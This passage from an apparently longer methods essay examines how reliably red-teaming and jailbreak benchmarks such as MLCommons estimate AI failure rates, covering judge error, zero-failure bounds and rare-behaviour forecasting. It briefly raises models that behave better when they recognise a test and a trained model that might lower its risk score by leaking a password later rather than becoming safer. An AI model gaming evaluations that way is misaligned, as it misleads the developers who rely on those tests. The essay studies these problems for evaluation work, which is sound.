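With four violations among 24 reviewed responses, the 95% range runs from 6.7% to 35.9%, which includes the true rate of 10%. If the team reviews 2,400 responses and finds violations at the expected rate, the range narrows to about 16.7% to 19.8%, and the team will confidently report a rate nearly twice the true one.

A team that knows how its sample was selected can correct for the selection. In the PRISM demonstration, an analyst who knew the selection rates could weight each chosen response 1/0.54 times as heavily as a rejected one. Red teams seldom know such rates, and Kawano and colleagues point out that a team can't confirm the selection process, or a correction for it, from the labelled responses alone.

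### How MLCommons chose its seeds

When selecting the MLCommons seeds, Maple and colleagues dropped every prompt that had defeated fewer than two of the twelve screening systems. Those prompts had no chance of selection, so giving more weight to the remaining prompts can't recover the dropped prompts' share of the population.

Requiring two failures raises the failure rate by removing the safest prompts, while ranking the rest by safe responses lowers it by removing the most dangerous ones. Together, these selection rules can erase a real difference between categories. Suppose two hazards have 1,000 candidate prompts each. For the first, 100 prompts cause two of the twelve systems to fail and the rest cause no failures, an average failure rate of 1.7%. For the second, 800 prompts cause two systems to fail and the rest cause no failures, an average of 13.3%. The selection would take 75 candidates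 from each hazard, and all 150 would have the same failure rate of 2/12, or 16.7%.

When MLCommons ran the final seeds as plain requests on its eight test systems, failure rates differed between hazards but were often far below what the seed selection might suggest. The test systems failed on only 1.56% of the violent-crime seeds, although every one of those seeds had drawn unsafe verdicts from at least 16.7% of the screening systems.

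The test systems may have been safer. Some seeds may also have passed the screening because the judge made mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time, a prompt that all twelve systems answer safely has a 12% chance of getting two or more flags. In a category with 1,000 such prompts, about 118 would pass. These would then rank above prompts that defeat many systems, because they have more safe responses. The human reviewers could confirm that a prompt asked for something harmful, but this wouldn't show that any system had complied.

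The seeds still suit a test of jailbreaks, but they estimate how often systems fail on short, clear requests that most earlier systems refused and at least two appeared to grant. Few people deciding on a release would ask for that number, and it is not the failure rate for violent crime or privacy in general.

### What judge errors do to the rates

The judge's mistakes also affect the published rates directly. Maple and colleagues report that, on the 859 human-labelled responses, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violations and missed 16.4% of the violations. If h is the share of violations it catches and f is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, the rate it reports will average

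observed rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

With h = 83.6% and f = 37.9%, the expected observed rate is at least 37.9%, even for systems that never fail. But the benchmark's overall rate under attack is 18.65%, and all the published hazard and attack-category averages are below 37.9%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives −42%, which is impossible, so the error rates from the labelled set can't hold across the benchmark.

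The judge must flag a much smaller share of the safe responses in the full benchmark. The next table shows which combinations would produce the overall rate of 18.65% if the judge still misses 16.4% of violations.

| True violation rate | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.7% | 100% |
| 5% | 15.2% | 78% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 55% |
| 15% | 7.2% | 33% |
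| 20% | 2.4% | 10% |

On that assumption, the true rate could lie anywhere between zero and 22.3%. This uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error, and running more prompts through the same judge wouldn't reduce it.

A judge's error rate is also an average over a population, in this case the labelled responses. These came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve systems, and may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the benchmark does. The labels are uncertain too. On a first set of 40 responses, nine reviewers agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but less well on whether a response legitimized the harm (0.54) or enabled it (0.63). Each remaining response had one labeller.

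If the judge's error rates are the same in every category, its mistakes make the categories look more alike. The formula turns a true difference between two categories into

observed difference = (h − f) × true difference.

A true gap of ten points would shrink to 4.6 points with the error rates from the labelled set, and to 7.2 points with the more plausible f of 11.4%. In the second case, hazards with a true mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points would appear to have a mean of 18.65% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The break-even would rise from 35 prompts per hazard to about 115. Rescaling the observed rates wouldn't lower it, because that would magnify the sampling noise as much as the differences. A poor judge is therefore a reason to use broader categories, though improving the judge would be preferable.

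Judge error could explain part of the narrow spread between MLCommons hazards under attack. Maple and colleagues say that attacked responses are harder to judge than responses to plain requests, so judge error probably shrinks the measured differences between hazards more under attack. But errors that are equally common across hazards can't change the order of the hazards, and the order changed considerably.

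If a judge's error rates differ between hazards, the observed failure rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose two hazards both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses for one and 15% for the other. Their observed rates will be about 12.9% and 21.9%. That nine-point gap is wider than the range of MLCommons hazard rates under attack. The judge applies a different rule to privacy and sexual content than to the other nine hazards, so its error rates may well differ.

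A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured average failure rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system and each jailbreak method. A team that wants to compare hazards also needs the error rates for each hazard, which requires people to label a random sample of responses in every hazard category.

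### Incident reports from deployed systems

Reports of real incidents seem to avoid the problem of artificial prompts, since each describes something that happened in use. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects such reports from sources that include 674 million news articles from 2022 to 2025, an archive of 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, and two existing databases of roughly 4,500 and 5,000 reports.

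A keyword search finds news articles that mention AI. A language model then separates articles about a specific incident, with an identifiable actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place, from commentary and general discussion. The program groups articles that appear to describe the same event, so that it doesn't count a widely covered failure many times.

These steps produce a count of reported incidents, but a failure rate also needs the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. A category's count depends on

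number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that become reports.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 privacy violations and 100 responses that help with violence. If one in 5,000 of the privacy violations and one in ten of the other responses reach the news, the database will contain two privacy incidents and ten violent ones, although privacy violations were 100 times as common. When a user gets forbidden instructions from a chatbot and never acts on them, there is usually no incident to report.

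Researchers who have examined incident databases say their persistent problems include uneven source coverage, unclear boundaries between incidents and uncertain facts. Source coverage can also distort trends over time. *RiskNet* draws on a licensed collection of Chinese news that begins in October 2023, so a rise in incidents around then could come from the sources. The size of the reporting bias probably also varies between categories, which distorts comparisons between them more than a uniform shortfall would.

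Incident reports are more useful for finding gaps in a red team's categories. A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen outside a test, and the team can check whether its categories cover it. If several cases don't fit, the team should add a category and write prompts for it, whatever the counts are. Incident reports also describe consequences, which a judge reading one response can't observe.

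A hazard that ranks high in both red-team results and incident reports deserves more attention than one that ranks high in only one, because the two sources have different biases. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because red teams read the news and may write more and better prompts about harms that journalists have already covered.

### Which estimates survive

Red-team observations are most reliable for measuring change on a fixed set of prompts. If a developer runs the same attack prompts before and after a repair, the prompts are equally difficult both times, so a drop in the failure rate is evidence that the repair helped on those prompts, though not necessarily on others. If the judge errs in the same way both times, the drop will look smaller than it is but won't turn into a rise.

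The MLCommons comparison of plain and attacked requests is less reliable, because jailbreaks change the form of the responses as well as their content. If the judge wrongly flags stories or blocks of code more often than other responses, some of the apparent effect of an attack is judge error. Fixed prompts also become less useful once a system has trained on them. The MLCommons seeds come from a public practice set, and Maple and colleagues intend to draw future seeds from a private set.

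Comparing systems on the same prompts removes differences in prompt difficulty, and a judge with equal error rates on all systems will preserve their ranking on average. If the judge's error rates differ between systems, the ranking can reverse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

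MLCommons assigns relative grades based on how many times higher a system's violation rate is than a reference system's. Errors that affect all systems equally keep them in the same order but change the ratio between their rates, although Maple and colleagues expect relative grading to absorb part of this shared error. If the reference system's true violation rate is 5% and another system's is 20%, the ratio is four and the second system's grade is "Poor". A judge that catches 83.6% of violations and wrongly flags 11.4% of safe responses would report rates of about 15.0% and 25.8%. The ratio would then fall to 1.7, and the grade would rise to "Fair".

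Ranking one system's hazards is harder to justify, since each hazard has its own prompts. Comparing the system with others can partly solve this. Suppose a system fails on 20% of both the privacy prompts and the fraud prompts, while comparable systems average 10% on privacy and 30% on fraud. Despite the equal failure rates, the system does worse than the others on privacy and better on fraud. This gives the developer a reason to look at privacy first, even if the fraud prompts were harder to refuse.

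Of the findings from red-teaming, absolute failure rates carry over least well to actual use. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the same caution applies to any rate measured on prompts chosen for their effect. A release decision that depends on whether the failure rate in use is below 1% needs a probability sample of actual use, with humans labeling at least a random subset. Kawano and colleagues cite Pinterest, which uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its policies.

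A random sample of past conversations can't represent attackers who haven't arrived yet, and it is an inefficient way to study rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none.

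## Categories in which no failure has been observed

If a system never fails in a category, the direct estimate of its failure rate is 0%, and the standard interval around that estimate has no width. But 24 prompts without a failure don't show that failure is impossible. A team can still calculate how high the true rate could be before seeing no failures would be surprising.

### The zero-failure bound

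If a system fails on a share p of prompts, n independent prompts will all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit is about 3/n unless n is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

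For 24 clean prompts the limit is 11.7%. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows for error at both ends, would stop at 14.2%.)

The upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in 167. Its upper limit is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so a doctor who compared those two numbers would reject the new agent even though it has caused no serious reactions. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's rate, with wide uncertainty around it, and update on the 167 patients, which gives an estimate of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

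When a category has no observed failures, its estimated failure rate depends heavily on the starting assumption. For 24 prompts without a failure, two assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral give 95% upper limits of 11.3% and 7.6%. Partial pooling bases the starting assumption on the other categories. If their failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate for a category with no failures in 24 prompts is 5.9%. If no category has a failure, the starting assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the system.

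### When every category is clean

Suppose a system passes all 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards. Pooling the 264 results gives an upper limit of 1.13% on the average failure rate, even if the rates differ between hazards. But the average would also be 1.13% if one hazard had a failure rate of 12.4% and the other ten had a rate of zero. The 24 prompts for that one hazard already limit its rate to 11.7%, so pooling greatly tightens the limit on the average without tightening the limit on the worst hazard.

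A team that reports "at most 1.1%" for each hazard is assuming that all eleven have the same failure rate. Observing no failures in any of them doesn't establish this, because a hazard that fails on one prompt in 20 would still show no failures in 29% of tests.

Even the 11.7% applies only to a hazard that the team picked before testing. If all eleven hazards had a true rate of 11.7%, at least one would come out clean in 43% of tests, and a team that then singled it out as safe would be wrong. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study limits that hold for every category with no observations at once. The simplest divides the 5% by the number of categories, M:

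1 − (0.05/M)^(1/n), or roughly ln(M/0.05)/n.

M has to include the categories that produced failures, because the team used the same data to learn which categories were clean. The table shows different ways to divide 264 clean prompts.

| Groups | Prompts per group | Limit for one group chosen in advance | Limit for all clean groups at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 24 | 11.7% | 20.1% |
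| 44 | 6 | 39.3% | 67.7% |
| 88 | 3 | 63.2% | 91.7% |

Colombi and colleagues' method can lower the limits in the last column when many of the categories have already produced observations. They also prove that no method that works for all possible rates can improve on ln(K/0.05)/n by more than a constant factor, where K is the number of clean categories. A team that wants a low limit for each of many narrow categories therefore has to run many more prompts.

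### How many clean prompts are enough

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a system must pass without a failure to support a claim of safety. One measure is false certification, the chance that a system with a given failure rate shows no failures in testing. At a failure rate of 1%, keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts, slightly more than all 264 MLCommons seed prompts combined.

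Testing each of the 187 combinations of hazard and mechanism with 299 prompts would take 55,913 prompts. Even then, if every combination had a true failure rate of 1%, about nine would show no failures by chance. To keep the chance of even one such result below 5%, the team would need 819 prompts per combination, or 153,153 in all.

Kaur's other measure is how far a clean result should shift someone's odds between two hypotheses, one with failure rate p and a safer one with half that rate. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds on the riskier hypothesis by

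(1 − p)/(1 − p/2).

If p is 1% and both possibilities start out equally likely, 24 clean prompts lower the probability of the riskier one only from 50% to 47%. The next table shows how many clean prompts Kaur calculates are needed to meet several standards.

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
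| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the standard in the last row.

If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, finding no failures can't halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For categories that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The preprint doesn't claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is below that rate, because nobody has reliable figures.

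A test with no failures is stronger evidence for the safer of two hypotheses when the failure rates being compared are higher. Suppose a riskier system fails on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%. Then 520 prompts without a failure divide the odds that the system is the riskier one by about 14. A single failure in 520 still divides them by about seven, because the riskier system would fail about five times on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure divide the odds by only 1.3, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.5.

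Seven of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examines have at least 299 items, but that counts the whole suite rather than a single category. The largest has 2,100 items in seven categories of 300, so each category barely exceeds the 299 needed at a 1% failure rate. Its items are also multiple-choice questions about safety rather than attacks.

### Whether the test could have found a failure

A clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have been more likely to fail the same test. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. One clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

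(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe system fails on 0.1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because the judge counts harmless fiction as a violation, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5. If it succeeds equally often against both, a clean result doesn't change the odds, however high the success rate. An attack success rate published alone therefore doesn't show how much a clean result from the same method should lower the odds.

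To measure q₁, a team needs a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a system known to be acceptable. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, the control will also make the test look more sensitive than it is.

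The control should match the category in question. Testers who write good role-play attacks but poor encoded ones will probably find no encoding failures, whether or not the system is safe. Their success rate across all mechanisms could still be high, so a control that pools all mechanisms would hide this weakness. Teams therefore have a reason to keep mechanisms separate when interpreting categories with no observed failures, even if they merge them to estimate a rate.

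### Fewer trials than prompts

Kaur's prompt counts and the zero-failure bound both assume approximately independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Another independent trial would need a different expert to start over without the first expert's notes.

Rewritten prompts cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a team rewrites each of 24 requests with eleven jailbreaks and sees no failures in 264 responses. If responses to the same request are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.1%. If they have a correlation of 0.3 and failure rates follow a beta distribution across requests, the limit is 2.7%. If all eleven versions of a request always produce the same result, it is 11.7%, the same as for 24 prompts.

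Repeating a test until it shows no failures also invalidates the bound. A system that fails on 15% of prompts has only a 2% chance of passing all 24 prompts in a set. If a developer makes an ineffective repair after each failed set and tries again with fresh prompts, the chance of passing at least one of ten sets is 18%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alarms from an AI-text detector, requires auditors to fix the sample size before seeing any results.

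A published 0% may be rounded down from a small number of failures. Two failures in 500 round to 0%, but they give an upper limit of about 1.3%, twice the limit for zero failures in 500. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published zero and near-zero results and finds that their denominators differ in kind. For an OpenAI result, the denominator is the number of repeated runs of one task, while for an Anthropic result it is the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly as n in the formula.

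### Types of failure nobody has seen

So far the team has known which category it was worried about. It may also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a type that no test has produced. The Good–Turing estimator, which Good published in 1953, answers this with a simple ratio:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures observed.

We can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type by removing each failure from the record in turn and checking whether its type would then be new. The type would be new if no other failure shared it, so the estimate is the share of failures that are the only one of their type.

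Suppose a red team has found 20 failures. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure falls in an unseen category is the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. Grouping the failures by hazard gives four categories, with eight, six, four and two failures. None has exactly one failure, so the estimate is 0%. Grouping the same failures by mechanism gives twelve categories with one failure each and four with two, so the estimate is 12/20, or 60%.

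Both calculations are correct, but one is about new hazards and the other is about new mechanisms. A claim that testing has covered nearly all types of failure therefore means little without the taxonomy used. If all failures belong to one category, the estimate drops to 0% at the second failure, and if every failure is its own type, it stays at 100%. A team could make its coverage look complete by merging categories after testing, or by filing anything unfamiliar under "other".

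Twenty failures are also too few for a precise answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error guarantee for the estimator with N observations. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N).

With 20 observed failures, the bound on the estimator's error is 118 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 10 points takes about 2,600 failures. The actual error will usually be smaller than the bound, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimator has very high variance.

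If a system fails on 10% of prompts and 60% of failures are of new types, 6% of prompts will produce a new type of failure. That 6% could come from one common weakness that the team missed by chance, or from 60 weaknesses that each affect one prompt in 1,000. The single weakness would be much easier for an attacker to find and for a developer to repair. Colombi and colleagues therefore put a limit on the frequency of the most common unseen category, rather than on the combined frequency of all unseen categories.

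#### Reusing attacks that work

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source. Red teams break this assumption whenever they return to attacks that worked before. If a team has recorded 20 failures, 12 of them from mechanisms seen only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will come from a new mechanism is 60%. If the team then reruns those 12 attacks and all of them succeed again, it will have 32 failures and no mechanism seen exactly once. The estimate falls to 0%, though the team has learned nothing about other mechanisms.

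Software testers face a similar problem. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance of finding something new. But many automated testing programs make new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the software. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) finds that this raises the chance of discovering a given error over time, so estimators that assume independent draws substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who stopped testing when such an estimate reached her target might need a test orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it. Automated red-teaming also revises earlier attempts, so these estimators probably understate the remaining risk there too.

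#### Deciding when to stop

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low enough will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets in each test session that no new type of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were exactly 1%. Each session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new type removes 99% of it. If the true chance is 1% or more throughout, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the chance has fallen below 1%. This takes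 302 sessions in a row without a new type, three more than the 299 needed for a test of fixed size. The full method needs a longer run because new types are common early in testing, and it spreads the money over bets that start at different times.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a new failure. Li and colleagues allow a fixed taxonomy, a measure of similarity between failures, or a rule that a failure is new if no existing repair would prevent it. The repair rule seems the most useful for a release decision, because it depends on what the developer can already handle and not on how finely someone drew the categories. The only substantial condition on any of these definitions is that recording more failures must never make a known type count as new again.

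On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing limit, whether or not that limit was corrected for repeated checks. Its basic form requires sessions drawn from the mix of tasks the system will meet in use. An extension allows a different mix if the developer knows how the two differ, but red teams rarely know this.

### Forecasting from near misses

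A result with no failures is more informative if the team can measure how close each prompt came to causing one. One prompt may draw a harmful answer once in 100 tries and another once in a million, but a team that samples one response to each will probably see two refusals.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance a prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses or, for a specific sentence or word, by calculating the probability directly from the model's output. They then use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more prompts. Each probability p becomes a score,

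score = −ln(−ln p).

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least p = 1/1,000,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least p = 1/10,000. On the line through these points, −ln p shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

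| Riskiest prompt among | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 such prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, but the forecast is that a much larger deployment would include prompts that cause failures fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

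A factor of ten is a large error if a release depends on a threshold, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate whether the true rate was 0.1% or 10%. But when the possible rates range from one in a billion to one in ten, a developer still learns far more from such a forecast than from a test in which no failures were observed.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which may not match the chance of getting useful instructions. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. All the forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but a popular system may receive billions of prompts.

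#### Training a model to be predictable

The forecast can also fail when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source, if one rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built an example in which a language model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts will contain no attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 will contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low.

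The same error occurred with prompts labeled "toxic" that real users had sent to chatbots. For all eleven models tested, the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word exceeded the forecast.

No forecasting method can accurately estimate the risk of a rare kind of prompt if the scores on common prompts carry little information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its risk easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This training could improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by using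 only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

On new passwords, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards. In a second experiment, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the factor was 14. Just training the agent to perform better did about as well, with a factor of 15. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 test sets.

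The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only on kinds of prompts used in training. The training also requires scoring as many prompts as the simulated deployment contains, so it is most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, such as by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in one set of models and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies from each trained model, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

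A separate forecast for each narrow category would have too little data. With 24 prompts in a category, the ten highest scores are nearly half of the sample and provide little evidence about failures as rare as one prompt in 10,000. A forecast over all categories uses more scores, but it can miss a mechanism that nobody tried. Choosing prompts from a fine taxonomy reduces that risk, if the team then weights each mechanism by its expected share of use.
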